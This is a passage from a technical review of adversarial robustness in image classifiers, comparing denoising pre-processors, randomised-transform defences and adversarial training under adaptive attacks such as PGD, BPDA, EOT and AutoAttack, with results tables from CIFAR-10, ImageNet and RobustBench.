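Here l is either the last convolutional layer or the logits, the class scores before they become probabilities. The training set contained 210,000 attacked pictures, made from 30,000 originals using FGSM and iterated versions of up to eight steps. With the logit version of this loss, the same U-net kept 69.2% accuracy at 16 levels, compared with 58.0% for ensemble adversarial training. A related version won the defence track of the 2017 NIPS contest, where random resizing came second.

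The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD removes some of the adversarial change and adds changes of its own that push the classifier towards the right answer.

CAP-GAN combines both kinds of consistency. Kang and colleagues adapted CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of pictures, and trained one generator to turn attacked pictures into clean ones and a second to do the reverse. The pixel-level loss contains a discriminator term like APE-GAN's and two more terms. One penalises changes to pictures that are already clean, and the other requires a picture that passes through both generators to come back unchanged. The feature-level loss has an attention term, which directs the generator to the regions where attacked and clean pictures differ, and a semantic term. For a cleaned picture x′, the semantic term is

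$$L_{\mathrm{sem}} = T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(f(x),T),\,p(f(x'),T)\big), \qquad p_i(z,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The temperature T, set to 10, flattens the probabilities, so the denoiser has to reproduce the scores of unlikely classes as well as the most likely one. The total loss is 0.7 times the pixel-level part plus 0.3 times the feature-level part. The attacked training pictures came from FGSM at 8 levels.

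### The first attacks through a denoiser

Shen and colleagues had given their "white-box" attacker access to the classifier but not to the APE-GAN generator. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks” are Not Robust*, added the generator to the loss of their existing attack and changed nothing else. The attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change it needed rose from 0.43 without APE-GAN to 0.72 with it, so the denoiser made the attack somewhat harder. But although APE-GAN was trained to remove perturbations, its cleaned images were about a third further from the originals than the attacked images were.

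Liao and colleagues had also computed their "white-box" attacks on the classifier alone, and they acknowledge in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks". In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reproduced that kind of test on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, and HGD kept 75% accuracy. They then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They point out that Gu and Rigazio had seen something similar on MNIST in 2014, when a denoising network protected against attackers unaware of it but left the whole system more vulnerable to informed ones.

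*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) confirmed the result using Liao and colleagues' released code and trained weights. Unmodified end-to-end PGD reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet at 4/255 and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Athalye and Carlini also rejected the oblivious attacker as a standard, partly because many published defences already withstood such an attacker.

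The same note covers Pixel Deflection, a defence that does obstruct gradients. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) designed it, in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, to stop attackers from differentiating through the pre-processor. It replaces about a hundred pixels, mostly away from the main object, with randomly chosen neighbours. It then smooths the result with a wavelet filter, which splits the picture into coarse and fine detail and shrinks the weaker components. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, it kept between 81.5% and 98.0% accuracy on pictures that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for the replacement step and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also made the classifier give a wrong label of their choice on 97% of pictures, counting a success only if the label appeared in nine runs out of ten.

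Athalye and Carlini did not test adversarial training alongside these two defences, so their note can't show how it would have performed under the same conditions.

### One codebase and one classifier

Kang and colleagues implemented all the defences in the same codebase, for the same small ResNet (a common type of image classifier), and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. The undefended ResNet scored 92.8% on clean pictures and 0.01% under 40 steps of PGD. Their adversarial training followed Mądry and colleagues in using seven-step PGD examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

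| Defence | Clean | Grey-box PGD, 40 steps | End-to-end FGSM | End-to-end PGD, 7 steps | End-to-end PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | 84.15 | 55.32 | 18.96 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| HGD | 87.68 | 84.77 | 26.60 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| CAP-GAN | 85.62 | 83.93 | 53.11 | 25.17 | 6.58 |
| Adversarial training | 78.10 | – | 58.46 | 48.09 | 45.22 |

The grey-box column is what Kang and colleagues call the conventional white-box setting. HGD's accuracy there is only three points below its clean accuracy. When the attacker also differentiates through the denoiser, HGD classifies about one picture in 10,000 correctly. HGD does neutralise the pictures in the grey-box test, nearly all of which fool the bare ResNet, but its score there is almost no evidence of how it handles other pictures within the perturbation budget.

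Kang and colleagues also computed attacks on a separately trained copy of the ResNet and transferred them to each defence. Under transferred 40-step PGD, HGD and CAP-GAN kept about 84.4% accuracy and adversarial training kept 77.46%. The denoisers led only because their clean accuracy was higher. The attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 0.6 points, CAP-GAN's by 1.2 and HGD's by 3.3.

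In this transfer test, FGSM did more damage to the three denoisers than 40-step PGD did. Kang and colleagues compare this with the effect of masked gradients, but that explanation doesn't fit well because the attacker never used a denoiser's gradient. It seems more likely that PGD's many small steps fit the image so closely to the network they were computed on that the attack loses its effect after denoising.

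Adversarial training has the lowest clean accuracy of the four, at 78.1%. This is almost 15 points below the undefended network, while the denoisers lose between 5 and 9 points. JPEG compression was lower still at 74.76%, but Kang and colleagues tested it only in other settings. If the 40-step figures are taken at face value, adversarial training classifies more pictures correctly overall than either HGD or CAP-GAN once end-to-end attackers have modified more than about one in six. Below that share, the denoisers' higher clean accuracy outweighs their losses under attack.

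### More steps and worse gradients

CAP-GAN's accuracy depends heavily on how many steps the attack runs. It trails adversarial training by about 5 percentage points under one-step FGSM, 23 points under seven-step PGD and 39 points under forty-step PGD. Between seven and forty steps, CAP-GAN's accuracy fell from 25.17% to 6.58%, while adversarial training's fell only from 48.09% to 45.22%. Because CAP-GAN's accuracy was still dropping so quickly, it would probably fall further with more steps, so even 6.58% may overstate its robustness.

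The type of gradient matters as much as the number of steps. Kang and colleagues tested the denoisers with three attacks that do without the exact end-to-end gradient. One was BPDA with the identity function. Another was Square Attack, the random search that is also part of AutoAttack. The third, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates the gradient from the system's outputs alone. The attacker draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, measures the loss L a small distance δ along v in both directions, and computes

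$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

Averaging this over many draws of v gives a usable estimate but requires a great many queries. The next table compares the three attacks with exact end-to-end PGD, again in per cent.

| Attack | APE-GAN | HGD | CAP-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA, 40 steps | 0.09 | 71.78 | 78.27 |
| SPSA | 51.33 | 31.26 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack, 5 restarts | 24.03 | 14.26 | 43.60 |
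| End-to-end PGD, 40 steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 6.58 |

Identity BPDA breaks APE-GAN, but HGD and CAP-GAN appear robust to it. The attack changes the image along the classifier's own gradient, and HGD and CAP-GAN have probably learned to counteract such changes, much as the two-pixel blur cancelled the grey-box attack.

Kang and colleagues' tests of CAP-GAN's components support this reading. With only the pixel-level loss, accuracy under identity BPDA was 0.34%, and adding the semantic term raised it to 38.71%. In the complete system, accuracy under this attack fell from 82.71% to 63.19% as the weight on the pixel-level loss rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Kang and colleagues infer that increasing this weight brings the denoiser's derivative closer to that of the identity function, which makes BPDA's approximation more accurate.

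An evaluator who tried only identity BPDA would have credited CAP-GAN with 78.27% accuracy, when the exact gradient leaves 6.58%. There is no reason to rely on an approximation when ordinary backpropagation works. Square Attack alone would also have overstated CAP-GAN's robustness, though by less, since the 43.6% accuracy it left is close to the 45.22% that adversarial training kept under PGD.

Kang and colleagues did not run these three attacks on the adversarially trained network, so their results don't show whether its score also depends on a misleading gradient. Uesato and colleagues had already tested a similar network with SPSA, also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of pictures withstood PGD but not SPSA. They call this far from conclusive, but it is the opposite of what they found for HGD, where the original paper's attack had missed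 nearly all the adversarial examples.

### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment covers one dataset and one small classifier. Kang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which had appeared the year before and might have lowered the score of adversarial training further. It could hardly have changed the ranking, since two of the three denoisers already scored zero and the third was close.

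A more serious difference is in the training examples. The adversarially trained network learned from multi-step attacks on its own current weights, which is nearly the attack it later faced. CAP-GAN learned from one-step attacks on a fixed classifier. Kang and colleagues do not state which examples they used for HGD and APE-GAN, but in the original papers those also came from attacks on classifiers without the denoiser. None of the three training methods includes an attack through the denoiser. The table therefore compares the defences as their designers proposed them, and it can't separate the effect of placing a network in front of the classifier from the effect of training on weaker examples. Liao and colleagues had suggested generating the attacks during training as future work, and later researchers retrained pre-processors against end-to-end attacks.

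### Two denoisers from 2025

Researchers still publish denoisers that appear to beat adversarial training. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) trains a denoiser to minimise pixel error, using both the picture and its wavelet components, and then retrains the classifier on the denoised pictures. It reports 83.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 64.81% for adversarial training. The paper describes no attack through the denoiser, so its result should be compared with the grey-box results in the 2021 table, where HGD scored 84.77%. The score for adversarial training is also suspiciously high. The stated test budget is 0.05, which would be about 13 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 1, yet Kang and colleagues measured only 45% to 48% for adversarial training under PGD at a smaller budget of 8 levels.

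Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *DDAD* because they attacked their whole system. They reused HGD's U-net but trained it to reduce both the classification error and the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between batches of denoised and clean pictures. In use, the system also relies on this distance to detect attacks. If a batch of 100 pictures looks clean, it goes straight to an ordinary classifier; otherwise, it passes through the denoiser first. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system had 67.53% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with EOT and 94.16% on clean pictures. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra training data, had 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.51% on clean pictures.

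This denoiser's reported results are better on both measures, but the adaptive attack came from the team that built the defence, and the detector's abrupt switch between two routes can hide gradients. The 67.53% also applies only to batches in which every picture is adversarial. When only a few are, the detector often passes the whole batch as clean, and those few reach the ordinary classifier without denoising. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on mixed batches fell from over 90% to about 80% as the share of attacked pictures rose to around 30%, the point at which the detector began to catch such batches reliably. An attacker who controls a small part of each batch would therefore often bypass the defence, whereas the protection from adversarial training doesn't depend on the other pictures in the batch.

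## Adversarial training under stronger attacks since 2018

Most early tests of adversarial training used PGD, the same kind of attack that generates its training examples. A network could do well on such a test by resisting PGD without resisting other small changes to its input. Croce and Hein checked this in 2020 by running AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers.

### Two well-known networks under AutoAttack

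The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 47.04% at 8/255. AutoAttack left 44.04%, a loss of 3 points. TRADES, a widely used variant from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), fell by 3.35 points, from 56.43% to 53.08%. Its training objective has one term for clean pictures and one for attacked pictures:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

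The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises the network when a permitted change δ moves its class probabilities p away from those for the clean picture. A larger β gives more weight to this stability and less to clean accuracy.

The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, under each of AutoAttack's four attacks alone and under all four together. The budget is 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

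| Training method or defence | Clean | Reported | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| One-step training, random start | 83.34 | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 |
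| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the PGD-trained network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is much weaker. Masked gradients would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Researchers have used this network as a standard target for new attacks. By 2021 the results of the best three attacks on it differed by a few hundredths of a point, although Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may by then have been overfitted to this network and the TRADES network.

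AutoAttack found lower accuracy than reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. The remaining network, already tested against PGD with 180 restarts, had an accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported.

Some of the largest drops in robust accuracy were in networks whose developers also called their method adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell by 23 to 40 points for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning and two versions of bilateral adversarial training. These methods change how the training examples are made, and their clean accuracy of about 90% to 93% was unusually high for robust networks. For all five, accuracy was at least 20 points higher under APGD with the cross-entropy loss than under APGD with the DLR loss. Ordinary PGD also uses cross-entropy, so it would probably have missed many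 of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step of the attack. Accuracy fell in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. Two of the tests were of ME-Net, a pre-processor that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 18.2% with an ordinary classifier and from 52.8% to 26.3% with an adversarially trained one.

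### Which defences the leaderboard admits

The same research group runs RobustBench, where most of the later results appear. Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each of its three exclusions:

- With zero gradients, an attacker needs either a gradient-free search, which is usually weaker, or BPDA with a substitute chosen for that defence.
- With random components, EOT may not be enough to find the adversarial examples. The label can also change between runs, so robust accuracy no longer means the same thing.
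- With an optimisation loop, backpropagation is very expensive or fails, and attackers usually have to design a loss by hand.

A new entry also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained weights so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The software prints a warning when Square Attack reduces accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, since this suggests gradient masking. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard lists the lower result as the "best known" robust accuracy.

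These rules exclude many randomised and test-time defences from the main ranking, whether or not they work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, and they planned to relax the rules once a reliable standard test existed for such defences. Adversarial training fills the top places, but given these exclusions, that is weak evidence against purifiers. The ranking is better evidence about how adversarial training has progressed.

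### The best results so far

The table shows that progress on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. All rows except the last come from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026. A WideResNet is a convolutional network described by its depth and width, so WRN-94-16 has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic version.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
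|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WRN-34-10, PGD training | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | Additional photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | Synthetic, mixed with real | 95.76 | 74.97 |

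The WRN-94-16 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes the paper gives for shallower networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it as first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports the higher figure in the last row. A vision transformer splits an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Theirs is similar in size to WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. They report an improvement of 3.9 points over the previous best, but the network they compared it with was from 2023 and scored 71.07%. The transformer leads WRN-94-16 by 1.3 points and was not on the April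 2026 leaderboard.

On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in the 2020 study. By mid-2024 the highest score on the leaderboard was 59.56%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that seven of the 24 highest-ranked models in February 2025 were the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, the transformer Swin-L, their smaller versions or models built on them. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L each have about 200 million parameters. Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench* that the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy.

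### Where the gains came from

Synthetic data contributed most on CIFAR-10. Researchers train a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures step by step, on the CIFAR-10 training set and then use its output for adversarial training. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic pictures while training a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, for a fixed length. With real pictures only, the network reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

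The quality of the synthetic images also matters. On RobustBench, a WRN-28-10 trained with 100 million images from a 2021 project reaches 63.38% robust accuracy, while one trained with 20 million images from a better diffusion model reaches 67.31%. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the generator may not explain the whole difference. Another model of the same size, trained with a different loss, reaches 67.73%. This is slightly above the 67.53% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their denoiser DDAD in 2025, although DDAD has higher clean accuracy.

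Larger networks and longer training add less. When Wu and colleagues replaced ViT-B/2 with the larger ViT-L/2, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training ViT-B/2 for three times as long raised it to 72.52%. They reached the full 74.97% with the larger network and five times the original training length. Switching from convolutions to a transformer made only a small difference to robustness by itself. ViT-B/2, which has a third of the parameters of WRN-70-16, scored 0.6 points higher.

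Architecture may matter more on ImageNet. In several networks, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This increased robustness to the ℓ∞ changes used in training, and increased it more for ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, which were not used in training.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this growth could continue. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For a perfect generator, the formula is

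$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. For a worse generator, B and E change with its Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much the statistics of synthetic pictures differ from those of real ones. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a plateau at about 90%.

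Reaching that plateau by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Training the record network took just over 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore expect further progress to depend on better algorithms, generators and architectures.

They also showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people, too, would classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, participants no longer saw a horse in one image that had originally shown one. The budget of 8/255 is meant to prevent this, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and an attack on a robust network often has to alter the features that people use as well.

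If the estimate is right, a perfect score on this benchmark would require the network to give labels that people consider wrong. The best networks, which are 25 points below a perfect score, would then be only about 15 points below human performance. But the human study was small, and the formula extrapolates well beyond 74%, the highest accuracy any of the WideResNets reached, so the close match between the two estimates could be partly a coincidence.

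### When the training attack is too weak

Adversarial training can fail because the attack used in training is too easy to evade. The best-known case is training on one-step FGSM examples, which can teach a network to mask its gradients. *Fast is better than free* (2020), by Wong, Rice and Kolter, showed that one-step training can still work if each attack starts at a random point within the perturbation budget. One-step training takes several times less compute than PGD training.

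Wong and colleagues also described a sudden failure they named catastrophic overfitting. After training has gone well for a while, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack keeps rising. Anyone monitoring only the training attack would think the network was improving, so they ran PGD on a small sample during training and stopped when accuracy collapsed. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that random starts do not prevent the collapse at larger budgets, and added a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points aligned.

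Networks that avoid the collapse are nearly as robust as PGD-trained ones. The network from *Fast is better than free* kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the larger network of Mądry and colleagues. Cascade adversarial training, which also relied partly on one-step examples, did much worse in the 2018 tests.

TRADES uses a multi-step attack, but it can mask gradients too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites 2025 work in which Li and colleagues found masking under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. They detected it by checking whether an attack had converged or had stopped where the loss could still rise, and they reduced it by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. The published TRADES network lost only 3.35 points under AutoAttack, so the problem seems to depend on the settings. The original network's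 test results may therefore not carry over to networks retrained with different settings.

### Other kinds of perturbation

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to the kinds of changes used in training, but this protection often transfers poorly to other kinds. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy was lower than random guessing. This test is very demanding because it includes attacks far stronger than those used in training. A low-frequency attack, which spreads smooth changes across the picture, also reduced one adversarially trained model's accuracy to 0.78%.

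Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied transfer between much more visible changes. They fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with half-transparent coloured shapes laid over half of the pictures. The networks coped with other arrangements of shapes but not with new colours. People classified over 93% of the masked pictures correctly, even when the shapes were more opaque. The experiment used neither PGD nor a small budget, so it bears only indirectly on ordinary adversarial training, but the pattern is similar.

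Croce and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 networks, especially those trained with an ℓ2 budget, often do better than ordinary ones on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images. They also found that protection varies between classes, with networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness particularly bad at recognising deer under attack.

### Lost clean accuracy and training cost

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, there was a published score for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average. The gap was 8.5 points for the 30 ImageNet models and 14.0 points for ten models on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

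These averages include many older models. They also include a few networks with high clean accuracy and almost no robustness, which make the drop in clean accuracy look slightly smaller. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary WRN-28-10 on the leaderboard. But most of them are larger and trained on millions of additional images, which would probably help an ordinary network too. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they reach 91.0%, while the ten most robust models average 77.94%.

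Robust networks also tend to be underconfident. Croce and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for the robust networks and 4 for an ordinary one. Rescaling the class scores after training closes much of this gap, but not all of it.

The improvements have made training very computationally intensive. Researchers now usually generate training examples with ten PGD steps. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this makes each iteration take about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Their analysis suggested that earlier teams had used more computation than necessary. By choosing a smaller network and more data, they surpassed the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in inference. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 on pictures 32 pixels wide for 10,000 epochs, using a large cluster of Google's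 TPU chips. At their reported speed, and with 50,000 pictures per epoch, this would take about 43 hours.

### How far reported accuracy moved

The AutoAttack study is the best evidence of how much reported robustness tends to change under stronger attacks. It covers 28 deterministic networks designed for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Eighteen of them, mostly trained with some form of PGD or a close relative, changed by less than 6 points, with a median loss of about 3. The other ten lost between 11.5 and 40 points. In the nine tests of randomised defences, which used two budgets, the losses ranged from 6 to 38 points, with a median of 23.

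Attacks stronger than AutoAttack have lowered the scores of networks defended by plain adversarial training only slightly. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the AutoAttack result and the best known result for these networks differ by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top network's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. Many of the CIFAR-10 results come from the teams that trained the networks, who had little reason to search hard for stronger attacks. Talluri reports that the margin decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but doesn't say by how much. That attack handles cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and misdirects the search.

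The changes are larger when a developer adds a component to an adversarially trained network. For example, MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal activations, and a stable neural ODE replaces the network's last stage with a differential equation. The next table gives robust accuracy (%) from the two leaderboards.

| Component and network | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
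|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, modified WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Stable neural ODE, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Each component appeared to add 1 to 5 points of accuracy under attack, but an attack adapted to the component reduced accuracy below what the original network had kept without it. The adapted attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, reusing adversarial examples computed on the original network was enough. Although these components sit inside or behind the classifier rather than in front of it, their apparent gains disappeared in the same way as those of many pre-processors. Bunzel still cites 75.28% as the robustness record.

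AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for the k-winners-take-all network. This network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients unreliable. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, while Square Attack with more restarts reduced it to 7.40%. An attack designed for the method reduced accuracy to 0.16%, though on a different network.

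Results based on PGD alone are still common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added an activation-rescaling module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66%, a gain of 9.5 points. The paper also reports results under AutoAttack, a stronger test, where accuracy rose from 44.28% to 47.28%, a gain of 3 points. The gain shrank because switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 11.4 points with the module, compared with 4.8 points without it.

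## Randomised transformations and learned compression

Many pre-processors either transform each image at random, to deny the attacker a fixed target, or apply lossy compression, to remove the adversarial perturbation along with other fine detail. Attacks using EOT and BPDA defeated simple versions of both in 2018. Later defences used far more randomness, or replaced JPEG with neural networks trained to compress images.

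### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many weak defences into one, known as BaRT. For each picture, BaRT draws up to ten transformations from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order with random settings. The pool includes adding noise, blurring, reducing the number of colour levels and changing the picture's frequency content. Raff and colleagues could defeat every transformation on its own, but expected that no single perturbation would survive all the combinations.

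NVIDIA's blog post *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* lists the ImageNet results. An undefended ResNet-50 had 76% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. BaRT lowered clean accuracy to 65% but raised accuracy under attack to 16% with five transformations and 36% with ten. Raff and colleagues reported a 24-fold improvement over an adversarially trained Inception v3, which had 1.5% accuracy under attack.

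That baseline was weak. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had the same 78% clean accuracy as the ordinary version, whereas making a network robust usually lowers its clean accuracy by several points.

The attack on BaRT was elaborate for its time. It used PGD with up to 40 EOT samples per step. For BPDA, Raff and colleagues trained a small network to approximate each transformation and backpropagated through these networks. All the attacks together took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers, and the blog post presents the amount of computation needed as a further advantage of the defence. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected that kind of argument about PixelDefend.

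### The attack that BaRT did not withstand

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that the imitation networks had made the attack too weak. The original code and weights were not public, so they built a replica and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, and each attack ran 40 PGD steps with EOT. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

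| Gradient of the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity function | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact wherever it exists | 25.24 | 26.06 |

The attack with exact gradients left the model half as accurate as the attack with imitation networks did. Even ignoring the transformations on the backward pass worked better than imitating them. Part of the reason is that each imitation network had five convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters and one with 3 × 3 filters, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 positions away. A random crop can move parts of a 224-pixel-wide picture much further than that. The networks had also trained on untransformed pictures, but in the attack most of them received pictures that other transformations had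 already altered, and one bad imitation in a chain of transformations can spoil the whole gradient.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build a stronger version of the defence. They assembled 33 transformations, with smooth substitutes for the non-differentiable ones, and used Bayesian optimisation to tune their strengths and probabilities automatically. The system averages the class probabilities over many random draws. On Imagenette, this version had 70.79% accuracy under standard PGD with EOT, compared with 89.04% on clean images.

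Their new attack lowered it to 6.34%. The main obstacle had been noise in the gradient. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of stochastic gradient descent after T steps shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. An attack on a neural network is not convex, but the formula suggests why noisy gradients make it slow. Instead of averaging the losses from separate draws, as standard EOT does, Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the class scores F over the draws and then computed a single loss:

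$$L = \max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t(x;\theta_i))$$

t(x; θ) is the picture after transformations with random settings θ. The loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, and its gradient varied less than that of cross-entropy. The attack also gave more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections, and used AggMo, an optimiser that combines several running averages of past gradients. Accuracy fell to 23% with AggMo alone, and to 51% with the new loss and shortcut weighting but no momentum.

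AutoAttack with ten EOT samples was nearly useless here, leaving accuracy at 85.46%. Its component attacks usually stop once the classifier gives a wrong answer, which a randomised classifier may do by chance, but the attacker needs an image that is misclassified on most draws.

The next table compares the tuned defence with adversarial training at 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, again in per cent.

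| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 0.00 |
| PGD adversarial training | 78.25 | 37.10 | 81.90 | 45.30 |
| TRADES | 87.43 | 33.19 | 81.26 | 46.89 |
| Random transformations | 89.04 | 6.34 | 81.12 | 29.91 |
| Random transformations, adversarially trained | 88.83 | 8.68 | 80.69 | 41.30 |

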